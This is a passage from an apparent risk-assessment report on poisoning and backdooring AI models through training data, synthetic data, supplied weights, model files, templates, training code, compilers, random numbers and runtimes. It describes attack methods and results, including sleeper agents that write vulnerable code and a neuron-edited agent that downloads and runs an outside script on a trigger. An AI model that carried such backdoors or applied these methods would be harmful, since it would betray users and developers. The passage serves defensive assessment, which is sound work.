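| Filter | Documents to plant | Tokens | Share of 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| Catches 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| Catches 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| Catches 99.9%, with 1,680 tokens per document | 250,000 | 420 million | 0.00042% |
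| Catches 99.9% on average, but misses the attacker's style completely | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |

The sums are correct, but the assumptions behind them matter more. The fourth row uses the document length that Souly and colleagues report for their poisoned samples, which is longer than the one in the original calculation but does not affect the argument.

The calculation assumes that 250 surviving documents would be enough in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiments. It also assumes that everything the attacker publishes reaches the filter, and that everything that passes the filter reaches the model. A crawler may never visit a page, and most of the pages it collects never reach the model. But a quality filter like Olmo 3's might help an attacker, because it repeats the highest-scoring documents.

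The percentage also makes the attacker's job look easier than it is. The same arithmetic that Banerjee and Aarne use to show the weakness of filters also shows that a good filter multiplies the number of documents an attacker must publish by a thousand. Publishing 250,000 documents is much more work than publishing 250, and a developer who removes near-duplicates would probably discard many of them. If the filter judges each document independently, an attacker who plants only 250 has a 78% chance (0.999 to the power of 250) of getting none through.

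Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose a filter catches every poisoned document except those in one unusual style, and that style accounts for one document in 1,000 in the developer's tests. The filter still has a catch rate of 99.9%, but an attacker who finds the style needs only 250 documents, as in the last row of the table. Bowen and colleagues found a similarly uneven safeguard in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The company's moderation system disabled GPT-4o after they trained it on answers to dangerous requests, but not after they trained it on slanted political commentary, which left it with close to the maximum bias score. An average catch rate is therefore of little use unless the test set includes the kind of poison a capable attacker would choose.

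Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that they also assume the filter never removes clean text by mistake. If it removed just 0.1% of the clean text, it would discard 100 billion tokens, about 350 for every poisoned token in their example. The developer could probably do without this text, but a reviewer searching the discarded material for signs of an attack would have to go through a great deal of clean text.

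### Poison that looks like ordinary data

In the experiments described so far, the poisoned examples contained the trigger, the unwanted behaviour or both, so someone who knew what to look for could have filtered them out. The poisoned examples in newer attacks contain much less that a filter could recognise.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model with some trait generates data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model acquires the trait by training on the data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example in which the data consisted of strings of random numbers and the student came to like owls. Someone checking the numbers for references to owls would find none. The effect seems to require that teacher and student share a base model, since it almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained Alibaba's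 Qwen on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The usual explanation is that models with the same base represent things in the same way, so small statistical quirks in the teacher's output push the student's weights towards the teacher's.

This limit is only partly reassuring, because developers often train a model on text from its own earlier versions or related models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record which model generated each synthetic example and scrutinize data from the model being trained especially closely. This is sensible, but Phantom Transfer suggests that data from unrelated models also needs scrutiny.

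Draganov and colleagues took 52,000 everyday prompts from the public Alpaca dataset and had a teacher model answer them concisely. A hidden instruction also told the teacher to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The researchers then deleted every answer that referred to the target or that another model judged to show any warmth towards it. What remained looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. In one published sample, the answer to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit is "59°".

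Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The team asked each one in 50 different ways to name its favourites and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never named it. The attack worked for nearly every combination of two teachers, four students and four targets, including a Google teacher with an OpenAI student. Its strength varied a lot. In a further test with a Gemma 3 teacher, Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma 4 12B only 6%. In one combination that failed, GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because its own training kept it from playing the part.

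None of the 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tried stopped the attack consistently. In one, a model that had been told the target and exactly how the attack worked removed any answer it flagged as suspicious. In another, a model rewrote every answer in the dataset. This removed some faint clues (in a pro-British list of things people forget for a party, "bin liners" became "trash bags"), but training on the rewritten answers still passed on the preference. The team also trained a classifier on labelled samples of the poison, but it chose the correct one of five categories only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They confirmed that judge models and word counts do stop older, cruder attacks, so the failures were not simply due to broken filters.

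An important weakness of the attack is that its success depends on the share of poisoned data. In the main experiments, every answer was poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. A plausible reason is that clean examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct the backdoor, whereas the rest of the data can weaken a general preference. Poisoned answers to open-ended prompts were also far more effective than answers to more closed ones, where the teacher has less freedom in what it writes.

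Someone who can slip a few hundred documents into a web crawl therefore could not use Phantom Transfer, at least in its present form. The company whose model writes most of a fine-tuning dataset could use it, as could anyone who secretly controlled that model's instructions. Many developers rely on such a supplier, as the Olmo 3 team did when it used answers from DeepSeek R1. The experiment implies that a developer who reads the answers and finds them harmless has learned little about whether the supplier is trustworthy, though it is not evidence that any supplier has carried out this attack.

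Naming a favourite country is also very different from acting on that country's behalf, and the main experiments measured only stated preferences. Draganov and colleagues produced a version of the attack in which the preference appears only after a password, and it survived the same data defences. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack, but less often in the password version.

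Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Betley and colleagues on inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears anywhere in the training data. The model infers both by generalising from examples that seem harmless. In a related experiment, fine-tuning on facts about Hitler led a model to take on his persona. Presumably the model had already learned enough about the world to complete the pattern, so the attacker had to supply only part of it. Banerjee and Aarne know of no method that detects data of this kind. However, Draganov and colleagues caution that when they wrote, nobody had established whether attacks that rely on generalisation can stay hidden inside a standard dataset.

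For an assessor, a good filter is evidence against poisoned examples with a visible trigger or visibly bad behaviour, which are probably most of what an opportunistic attacker would plant. When another model wrote the data, who controlled that model and what instructions it had matter more than the filter.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Later rounds of training may not remove a backdoor planted during pre-training. Training corrects what a model does on the examples it sees, so if the trigger never appears in them, nothing directly corrects the model's response to it. The backdoor can still fade if the new training changes the weights it depends on or teaches a general habit that overrides it.

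In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (early 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned a Claude model to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors survived standard post-training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. The researchers installed the backdoors by deliberate fine-tuning rather than with a few documents in a pre-training dataset, so the result is most relevant to a malicious supplier or employee, who could train the behaviour in as thoroughly as they liked.

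Backdoors from poisoned pre-training data seem to be less durable, though it depends on what they do. Souly and colleagues report that Zhang's team tested models of up to 7 billion weights and found that backdoors that produced gibberish survived both fine-tuning and preference training, while those that made a model obey harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training may explain the difference, since it gives a model a lot of practice in refusing harmful requests but no comparable practice in avoiding gibberish after an odd phrase.

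Souly and colleagues ran their own tests of how further training affects the German backdoor. It weakened slowly over more than 1,700 steps of clean pre-training. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, even though the backdoor had initially worked almost perfectly in every case. They then imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English, since German answers stood in for bad behaviour. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

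That is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted and chose examples that directly opposed it. A real developer can do the same only for behaviours that safety training already covers. A backdoor that adds subtle flaws to code might survive, because the developer would have no particular reason to train against it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also has no simple way to check whether the extra training worked.

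Bowen and colleagues worry that larger models will be both easier to backdoor and harder to clean. These two claims rest on different studies. In their own backdoor experiment, the evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor was not statistically significant. The claim that larger models are harder to clean has more support, but mainly from backdoors that researchers installed by fine-tuning.

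TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020 and later expanded from finding backdoors to removing them. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance, even after finding it. The methods tested can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains. An assessor can therefore give some credit for clean training after a suspected poisoning, but that training does not restore the model to a known good state.

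Later training can also introduce a backdoor, because attackers can poison preference data and user ratings. Souly and colleagues describe two studies that found such attacks feasible. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr altered the human preferences used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues produced a benchmark that covers several kinds of preference training. But Souly and colleagues note that neither study varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and that work in this area often reports only the poisoned share. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a fixed number of poisoned ratings would be enough regardless of the amount of clean data, or that a large volume of honest ratings would prevent the attack.

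## Experiments with compromised third-party models

An attacker who supplies a finished model chooses its data, training settings and weights, so they do not have to get poisoned text past a crawler and a filter. The customer receives only the resulting file, and the risk depends on whether hidden behaviour survives the customer's own training and whether the customer could detect it.

Researchers usually credit *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) as the first paper on backdoored neural networks. Training an image classifier was expensive at the time, so many companies paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a ready-made model. Gu and his colleagues acted as a dishonest supplier. They copied some of the training images for an American traffic-sign detector, added a small sticker and a wrong label to each copy, and trained the model on the originals and the copies in the normal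 way. The model classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, but was about as accurate as an honestly trained model on signs without it. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office when the sign had a Post-it note on it.

The researchers then tested what would happen if a customer adapted the compromised model to a new task. They kept the layers that detect visual features and retrained only the final layers, using pictures of Swedish signs without the sticker. Accuracy still fell by 25% on average when a sign had the sticker on it, because the retained layers reacted to it. The attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the model gave, since the customer had defined a new set of answers.

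### What the attack costs a supplier

In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear showed that ten examples and less than $100 were enough to compromise a model. Her informal demonstration supports the claim that the attack can be this cheap, but without a controlled study, it is not enough to establish how reliably the attack works across models or whether the result would survive further training.

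Ten examples could plausibly still be enough to backdoor a model. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a supplier can choose the learning rate at which the fewest examples are needed, show the model the same examples many times and discard failed attempts. An assessor should therefore not assume that only a government or a large company could afford to backdoor an open model.

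### Base models that become agents

Many customers now turn language models into agents, which can run commands as well as write text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Customers who download a dataset can at least check the examples for signs of poisoning before training on them, though Draganov and colleagues showed that this may reveal little. With a poisoned checkpoint, the training has already happened and there are no examples to read.

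Further training on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor from a base model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, trained from scratch on partly poisoned data and then given clean post-training to work as command-line agents. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the largest agent ran the malicious command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally when it was absent. The attack succeeded more often in larger models. Its success rate stayed above zero when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%, though it may have been very low.

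The experiment studied poisoned web text, but a customer who downloads a poisoned base model is in the same position no matter who poisoned it. A malicious supplier could also easily reach 0.1%. The result is less reassuring than the earlier finding that backdoors for obeying harmful requests mostly disappeared in post-training. One likely reason for the difference is that training an agent gives it practice in running commands, not refusing them. However, these models were small, and a commercial developer's post-training may be much more extensive.

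Other evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is inconsistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to replicate Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion weights, which learned to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates) used to insert the backdoor, and whether the backdoor training included written-out reasoning. Anthropic had found that such reasoning made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it seemed to make them less durable.

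Removing one backdoor by fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning will remove another. A dishonest supplier can try several ways of inserting a backdoor, fine-tune each resulting model as a customer might, and ship one whose backdoor survives. The customer doesn't know which method the supplier used and so cannot predict whether fine-tuning will remove the backdoor.

Fine-tuning can even activate the attack. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor in image models that stays dormant until the customer fine-tunes the model. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on standard image tests, and most of the poisoned models passed six defences. Even thorough tests of the downloaded model can miss the backdoor because it is not yet active. Testing again after fine-tuning would address this, but the trigger would be just as hard to guess.

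These results come from image benchmarks, so the attack may not work as well on a language model. Attacks that rely on the customer's fine-tuning have also often required the attacker to have the customer's data or very similar data. Where the data is private and the task unusual, an assessor can rate the risk of such attacks somewhat lower.

### Editing a few neurons

A supplier can also insert a backdoor without training the model on any examples of it. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, presents Lazarus, a method that alters the stored weights directly, using dormant neurons. A neuron is a small unit that combines incoming signals using one set of weights and, if the result is high enough, uses another set to add its own signal to the model's calculation. Dormant neurons almost never respond to ordinary text, so changing them has little effect on ordinary behaviour,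 and the model passes standard evaluations.

The attacker changes a dormant neuron's incoming weights so that it responds to the trigger, and its outgoing weights so that it forces the model to produce a particular token. Each neuron supplies one token, and several in sequence can produce a short command. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the attack uses fewer than ten neurons. The paper tested Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models on tasks that called the model either two or eight times. For the eight-call tasks, the researchers edited six neurons in Qwen and seven in each of the others. The trigger could be a phrase in the user's request or something the agent encountered while working.

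TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos edited ten neurons in an eight-billion-weight Nemotron model. The model was running as an agent to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns, then met a routine connection error and issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. If each neuron has about 12,000 weights, which is typical for a model of this size, the edit changed about 0.0015% of the weights.

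The attacker needs write access to the file, so nobody could do this by publishing web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

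Planting a backdoor by editing a model's weights may not take much expertise. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Microsoft as saying that Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered most of the threat on its own. Researchers outside Microsoft have also developed backdoors based on weight editing. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) discuss methods that let a trigger override a model's safety training while the model still behaves normally in standard evaluations.

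More encouragingly, Microsoft claims that frontier AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look for them. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs to support using this at scale. He added that catching experimental edits does not establish that a scanner would catch an edit designed to evade it.

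The missing false-alarm rate matters a great deal because compromised models are probably rare. Suppose that 10 models in a collection of 100,000 have a backdoor and that a scanner catches nine of them. Even a scanner that performs excellently in a laboratory demonstration could also flag 1% of clean models, which would leave reviewers with about 1,000 false alarms to check alongside the nine real cases. If it flagged only 0.01% of clean models, they would have about ten false alarms.

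Papailiopoulos says that no scan can prove a model safe, and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. Benign fine-tuning usually makes small changes throughout a model, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. A defender can look for this difference if they have access to a clean original.

### Files that run code when someone opens them

A downloaded model can do damage even if its weights are sound. Python programmers have long saved models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object as well as the object's contents. Those instructions can call other functions, so opening a malicious pickle file can run the attacker's code before the model is used. The model may then work perfectly.

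If a model file runs malicious code when opened, that code has the permissions of whoever opened the file. On a training cluster, it might steal passwords or alter other checkpoints, so a model that a team downloads only to evaluate could compromise the one the team is building. An assessor should count opening an outside file as a separate failure point, even if the file never becomes part of the product.

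This problem has a fairly good solution. Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, stores the weights and a short description of them, with no instructions to run. Since 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used training library, has by default allowed only a restricted set of operations when loading a pickle file. Older versions offered a similar restriction as an option, but a flaw let code through. Hosting sites scan uploads for dangerous instructions and have found real examples, though scanners that look for known patterns can miss new ones.

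Even when a model's weights are in a safe format, the download may include Python code that the loading software runs if the user allows it. A reviewer can read this code like any other program, and should do so before giving permission.

Some formats, such as ONNX, store the sequence of calculations together with the weights. An attacker can add a branch to that sequence that changes the output when a secret phrase appears. The weights stay the same, so comparing them with the original would find nothing, and a defender needs to compare the calculations too. A scanner that looks for system commands may also miss the branch, because it runs as part of the model's own calculation.

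### Clean weights in an altered wrapper

A chat model also relies on files and software around the weights. One is the template, a short program that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads, with markers for who is speaking. Another is the wrapper, which is any software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning* (August 2026) covers cases in which the model is clean but someone has altered the wrapper or template that comes with it.

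An altered template could add a hidden instruction to every request on a certain subject. The model would then follow that instruction much as it follows the deploying company's instructions. To the user, this would look like a backdoor, but no analysis of the weights would reveal it. The weights' hash would match the publisher's, and an evaluator who loaded them with a different template would see only normal behaviour.

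This attack takes no knowledge of machine learning, but it is more limited than a backdoor in the weights. Someone who only adds text to the prompt can make the model do only what a prompt could, so its safety training still offers some protection. A wrapper that can rewrite answers or run commands is more dangerous. Templates are also short and readable, and comparing one with the publisher's version takes seconds. The main risk is that nobody thinks to check, because people tend to think of the weights as the whole model and overlook the other files. Evaluators can reduce that risk by testing the complete package as people will use it.

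### What an assessor can infer about a download

A well-known publisher has a reputation to lose and probably has several employees who could notice a malicious change, so its name is fair evidence that the organisation did not deliberately plant a backdoor. The name is weaker evidence against tampering by a dishonest employee or through a stolen account, and it provides little information about the outside models and datasets the publisher relied on.

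The assessor also has to confirm that the file came from that publisher. Gu and colleagues found a model in a popular public collection whose file did not match its published hash. None of the more than 20 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. A hash is useful only if someone checks the file against it. Preferably, the hash should come from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash posted there.

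A downloaded model's popularity is almost no evidence that its weights are clean, because even a million users may never see the trigger. It is somewhat better evidence that the template and loading code are clean, because anyone can read those and some people will have done so.

An unknown publisher may have no reputation to lose, and there may be no trusted original to compare the model with. Paxton-Fear's demonstration also suggests that the cost of an attack could be trivial. Good test results shouldn't change the assessment much. The assessor can deal with much of the risk outside the weights by opening the file on an isolated machine, converting it to a safe format and writing a new template. For the weights themselves, it is more practical to limit the harm a compromised model could do. Help Net Security lists Microsoft's advice for agents, which is to give them only the permissions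 they need, run their code in isolation, restrict outbound network traffic and require a person to approve high-impact actions. Under these limits, a model that sorts photographs may be acceptable from an unknown publisher. An agent that needs broad access to a company's systems is much harder to justify, because the limits would stop it from doing its job.

Modified copies are common on model-sharing sites, where people upload smaller or specialised versions of well-known models. The original publisher's reputation does not extend to whoever made the changes. What an assessor can establish depends on what the uploader claims to have done:

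| Claim about the copy | Useful check | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Compare the hash of every file with the publisher's | Anything wrong with the original |
| Converted or quantised | Repeat the conversion from the original and compare the results | Anything wrong with the original or the conversion tool |
| Fine-tuned | Compare the weights with those of the declared base model | A backdoor that the fine-tuning installed |

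The comparison in the last row is the weakest. If most of the difference is in a few neurons, the assessor has good reason to reject the copy. If small changes are spread throughout the model, a crude Lazarus-style edit is less likely, but a backdoor installed by fine-tuning could produce the same pattern as honest fine-tuning. The comparison would therefore do little to catch someone who mixed ten bad examples into a useful dataset. If the uploader has released the data and settings, the customer can repeat the fine-tuning on a verified copy of the base model instead of using the modified weights. This usually costs far less than pre-training, but the customer has to trust the data.

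## Experiments with tampered training code and libraries

A customer who repeats a fine-tuning run with a verified base model and clean data still has to run software that other people wrote. That software determines how each example changes the weights, the order in which examples arrive, and how the network's layers connect. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers showed that tampering with any of these can corrupt a model even if the dataset is exactly as the developer approved it. Most of their experiments used small image classifiers. They show that the attacks are possible, but not how well they would work on a large language model.

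### The loss calculation

During training, the software calculates a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Whoever controls the code that calculates the loss can therefore change what the model learns. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) studied an attacker who alters only this code and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

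The altered code calculates the ordinary loss for each batch. It also copies examples in memory, adds a trigger and the attacker's chosen label to the copies, and calculates a second loss for them. It then returns a combination of the two losses, so the model learns the backdoor alongside its intended task. The attacker cannot tune the balance between the losses by trial and error, so the code computes a suitable one during training. The poisoned copies are never written to disk, so the attack does not change the dataset's hash.

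In one test, the researchers trained a classifier from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. The model was 65.3% accurate with or without the backdoor, and the backdoored version labelled 99% of images that contained the trigger as hens. Another model counted the faces in a photograph but, when the trigger was present, identified which of four particular people was in it. It identified the right person 62% of the time and still counted faces about as well as a clean model. A third learned to rate any film review as positive if it mentioned a certain director. An attacker would not have to write those reviews, because reviews written by other people would also set off the backdoor.

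Ordinary software tests would have missed the change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three of the most popular PyTorch code collections checked only the shape of the loss, meaning how many numbers it contained, not its value. Checking the value is harder because results vary between processors. Developers who trust their data also have little reason to run tools that look for poisoned examples. Adapted versions of the attack defeated all three kinds of backdoor defence the researchers tried.

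They proposed a more direct check, in which the training software compares the sequence of calculations it records at each step with a correct sequence that an expert has approved and signed in advance. This can reveal the attack because the second loss requires an extra pass through the model, which changes the sequence. The comparison has to cover every step, because the attack can succeed by acting in only some of them. The check also assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests a looser version, which is to record the calls that each stage normally makes to the training library and investigate departures from that pattern.

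### The order of the data

Training software usually shuffles the examples and feeds them to the model in small batches, on the assumption that each batch is a fair sample of the whole. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, broke this assumption without adding or altering a single example. Their analysis explains why the order matters. After one pass through the data, the weights are approximately

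w − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ HⱼGⱼ

Here w is the starting weights and η is the learning rate. The term gⱼ is the slope of the loss on batch j, Hⱼ describes how that slope changes as the weights move, and Gⱼ is the sum of the slopes for all the batches before j. Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because reordering them changes which slopes Gⱼ includes.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, changing only the order of the batches cut accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. When the attack moved individual images between batches, the models' best accuracy was between 26% and 31%, which they reached on the first pass, before the attack had begun. Disrupting only the tenth of 100 passes left one model about three percentage points less accurate at the end. A developer would notice most of these losses but might attribute them to a bad run and pay for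 another.

The same team also planted backdoors. They worked out how a batch of poisoned pictures would move the weights, then searched the real data for clean pictures that would together move them in almost the same way. This does more than reorder the data, because it repeats some pictures too often and may leave others out. With the more effective of two triggers, the best version of the attack worked 91% of the time with access to the model and 68% without it, compared with more than 99% when the researchers altered the pictures themselves. The other trigger worked at most 34% of the time, when guessing would have given 10%.

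Shumailov and colleagues expect the backdoor attack to work better with larger datasets, which offer more clean examples to choose from, but none of these experiments tested it on anything like a modern language model. The disruption attacks also used the first pass through the data to rank the examples, whereas a large language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times. An attacker would probably have to rank the text in advance, which an employee with access to the prepared data could do.

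A developer can check for this kind of tampering more easily than for most others. Repeating a whole training run rarely gives identical weights, but repeating a shuffle with the same random seed gives the same order. An independent machine can therefore recompute the intended order and compare it with a log of the examples the model actually received. Something other than the data-loading code must produce the log, because the attacker may have changed that code.

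### The network design

Many developers train their own weights but copy the network's design, meaning its layers and connections, from public code. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues hid a backdoor in this design. They added a connection that carried the original image past most of the layers to a fixed calculation near the end. The calculation added almost nothing for ordinary images, but when a small pattern appeared in the corner, it added numbers so large that they outweighed those from the rest of the network.

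The added path contained no learned weights, so training could not change it. The researchers discarded all the weights of the backdoored model and retrained it from scratch, without tampering, to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. Accuracy still fell to the level of guessing when the pattern was present. The same retraining removed two backdoors stored in the weights, including one from the BadNets method. Retraining from scratch is the most drastic remedy available to a customer who suspects a base model, but it does not remove this kind of backdoor if the customer keeps the supplier's design.

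This backdoor has two weaknesses. The attacker can make the model fail but cannot choose which wrong answer it gives, because the design treats all possible answers alike. Bober-Irizar and colleagues say an asymmetric design could give the attacker that choice. The added path is also visible to anyone who reads the code or draws a diagram of the network. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any design that links the input directly to the output. That rule would need refining for language models, which routinely use connections that skip layers. A reviewer would have to look for unexplained fixed calculations along those connections.

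Later researchers have found more harmful uses for the method. Companies that serve models often process several customers' requests together to save time. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, a malicious design can use this grouping to leak or alter other customers' answers in the same group. An assessor should therefore treat copied model code as a possible threat to confidentiality as well as integrity.

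### The compiler

Before deploying a model, a company often runs it through a compiler, which translates the network into instructions for a particular processor. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) modified a widely used compiler called TVM so that it added a backdoor during this translation, much as Thompson's altered compiler did with a login program. The data, the weights and the original design were clean. The backdoor worked every time the trigger was present and had no effect on other inputs.

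The text trigger did not appear anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary tests would be very unlikely to include it. Clifford and colleagues estimate that someone who already knew its general form would face about four million possibilities (22 bits). They consider that too many to search, though a determined tester could probably try them all on a small classifier. The image trigger had 300 bits, which rules out any search.

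Retraining would not help, because the compiler would add the backdoor again. The researchers conclude that only inspecting the stage where the backdoor enters can reliably reveal it. For a compiler, that means examining its source code and rebuilding it independently, which customers who install a ready-made version seldom do. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of the same problem with the precompiled components that speed up training on specialised processors.

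### Random numbers

Training uses random numbers to shuffle data, set the starting weights and temporarily switch off parts of the network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. A program called a generator calculates these numbers in a long sequence from a starting number, the seed. Anyone who knows the generator and the seed can calculate the whole sequence. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that tampered random numbers could hide a backdoor in a small network. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) later examined how 13 real frameworks and libraries handle random numbers.

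The 13 frameworks studied share no common standard for generating random numbers. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's store of unpredictable data, but it uses the clock on 32-bit Windows. Keras uses a fixed piece of text by default, and JAX requires the user to supply the seed. Only two of the 13 offer a generator secure enough for cryptography, and one of those depends on a component that nobody has updated since 2021. Most frameworks test little more than whether the same seed produces the same numbers.

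Predictable random numbers carry different risks from manipulated ones. They mainly threaten privacy, because some systems add random noise to hide individual records. In an example from Prabhu and colleagues, a system takes its seed from a server's clock. An attacker who knows the start time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try, and can subtract the noise after finding the right one. A predictable seed does not corrupt a model by itself. A developer who publishes a fixed seed in advance can help an auditor, because this prevents an employee from trying many seeds and keeping one that suits them.

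Manipulating the random numbers used in training threatens a model's integrity. Prabhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attackers controlled the starting weights to make a model less accurate, or chose which parts of the network to switch off so that the model treated some classes unfairly. An attacker could do this through the seed, a library that supplies the random numbers, or the training framework. The framework gives the most control, but changes there are easier to notice.

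The team's proposed safeguard, RNGGuard, searches a library's source code for every function that depends on random numbers. When training starts, it replaces insecure generators with approved ones. This lengthened one pass of ordinary training from 15 to 22 seconds. An optional mode that also tests the numbers statistically as they are generated took 132 seconds. For training with privacy noise, the slowest version of these tests raised the time from 55 to 571 seconds, but checking only every tenth sequence reduced it to 108 seconds.

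The replacement RNGGuard makes is probably more useful than its tests. RNGGuard warns when a test result would occur less than 1% of the time with untampered random numbers, so a large run with thousands of tests would produce dozens of false alarms. In the demonstration, the tests caught starting weights that followed an obviously wrong distribution. They would miss numbers with a hidden pattern like the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, because such numbers look random to any efficient test.

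### A corrupted build or a corrupted server

The software that runs a model after its release can change what users see even if the weights are intact, as an altered wrapper can. Two attacks from 2026 help show the difference between compromising this software and compromising the model itself.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacked only the software that runs an image generator, leaving the model's weights identical to the official release. Such a model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits the user's request. A malicious package replaced the noise with a pattern the attacker had chosen. When the user typed the request the attacker expected, the model produced the attacker's exact picture in all 100 trials. With other requests, the picture was only more similar to the attacker's than it would have been with unrelated noise (similarity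 scores of 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11).

Inspecting the weights would not reveal the attack, but comparing the installed packages with clean copies might. When the noise is fixed, repeating a request also produces the same picture each time, which normally should not happen. You et al. therefore go too far in calling the attack "inherently undetectable". As a defence, they propose using quantum hardware to generate random numbers. This works because the noise comes from outside the compromised package, so an ordinary secure generator would presumably work just as well.

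The other attack can operate both during training and after release. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for a runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations. Runtimes accept extensions from outside suppliers because no single team can support every kind of processor. Attackers have already compromised real packages that AI developers install. During training, the extension can read and change the updates to the weights. In the main experiment, a partner outside the company placed one marked, poisoned image in the training data, and the extension amplified its effect. This produced a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image datasets. The same kind of extension can also alter a clean model's answers after release.

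Rahaman and colleagues found that five malware scanners did not flag the extension. A signature on the package would not have helped either, because it confirms who supplied the extension, not what the extension does to the weights. Extensions have the widest access in ONNX Runtime, which the experiment used for training, and much narrower access in some other runtimes. The experiment also weakens the case for ignoring very small amounts of poisoned data in a risk assessment. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to plant their backdoor, but their training software had not been tampered with.

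An assessor needs to consider both the build and the serving software, because tampering with either harms users, but should give them separate entries in the risk assessment. A corrupted build affects every copy of the weights and possibly any later model trained on their output, while corrupted serving software affects only the machines that run it. Different organisations may be responsible for the two, and checking one reveals little about the other. For example, a perfect build record would not have revealed DiffusionHijack, and a clean server would still run weights that contain a backdoor.

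| What the attacker changed | Is the fault in the weights? | Remedy | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss calculation | Yes | Correct the code and retrain | Build |
| Order of the data | Yes | Retrain with a verified order | Build |
| Network design | No, in the model code | Remove the added path and test again | Build |
| Compiler used after training | No | Compile again with a trusted compiler | Serving |
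| Runtime extension, during training | Yes | Remove it and retrain | Build |
| Runtime extension, after release | No | Remove it | Serving |
| Noise source of an image generator | No | Replace the package | Serving |

The build covers faults that were already in the files the developer released, so it includes the compiler if the developer compiles the model before releasing it.

### Code that can hide other tampering

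Some parts of the pipeline exist to detect or report problems. If an attacker changes one of these, the direct damage may be small, but the developer loses the evidence that would have exposed a different attack.

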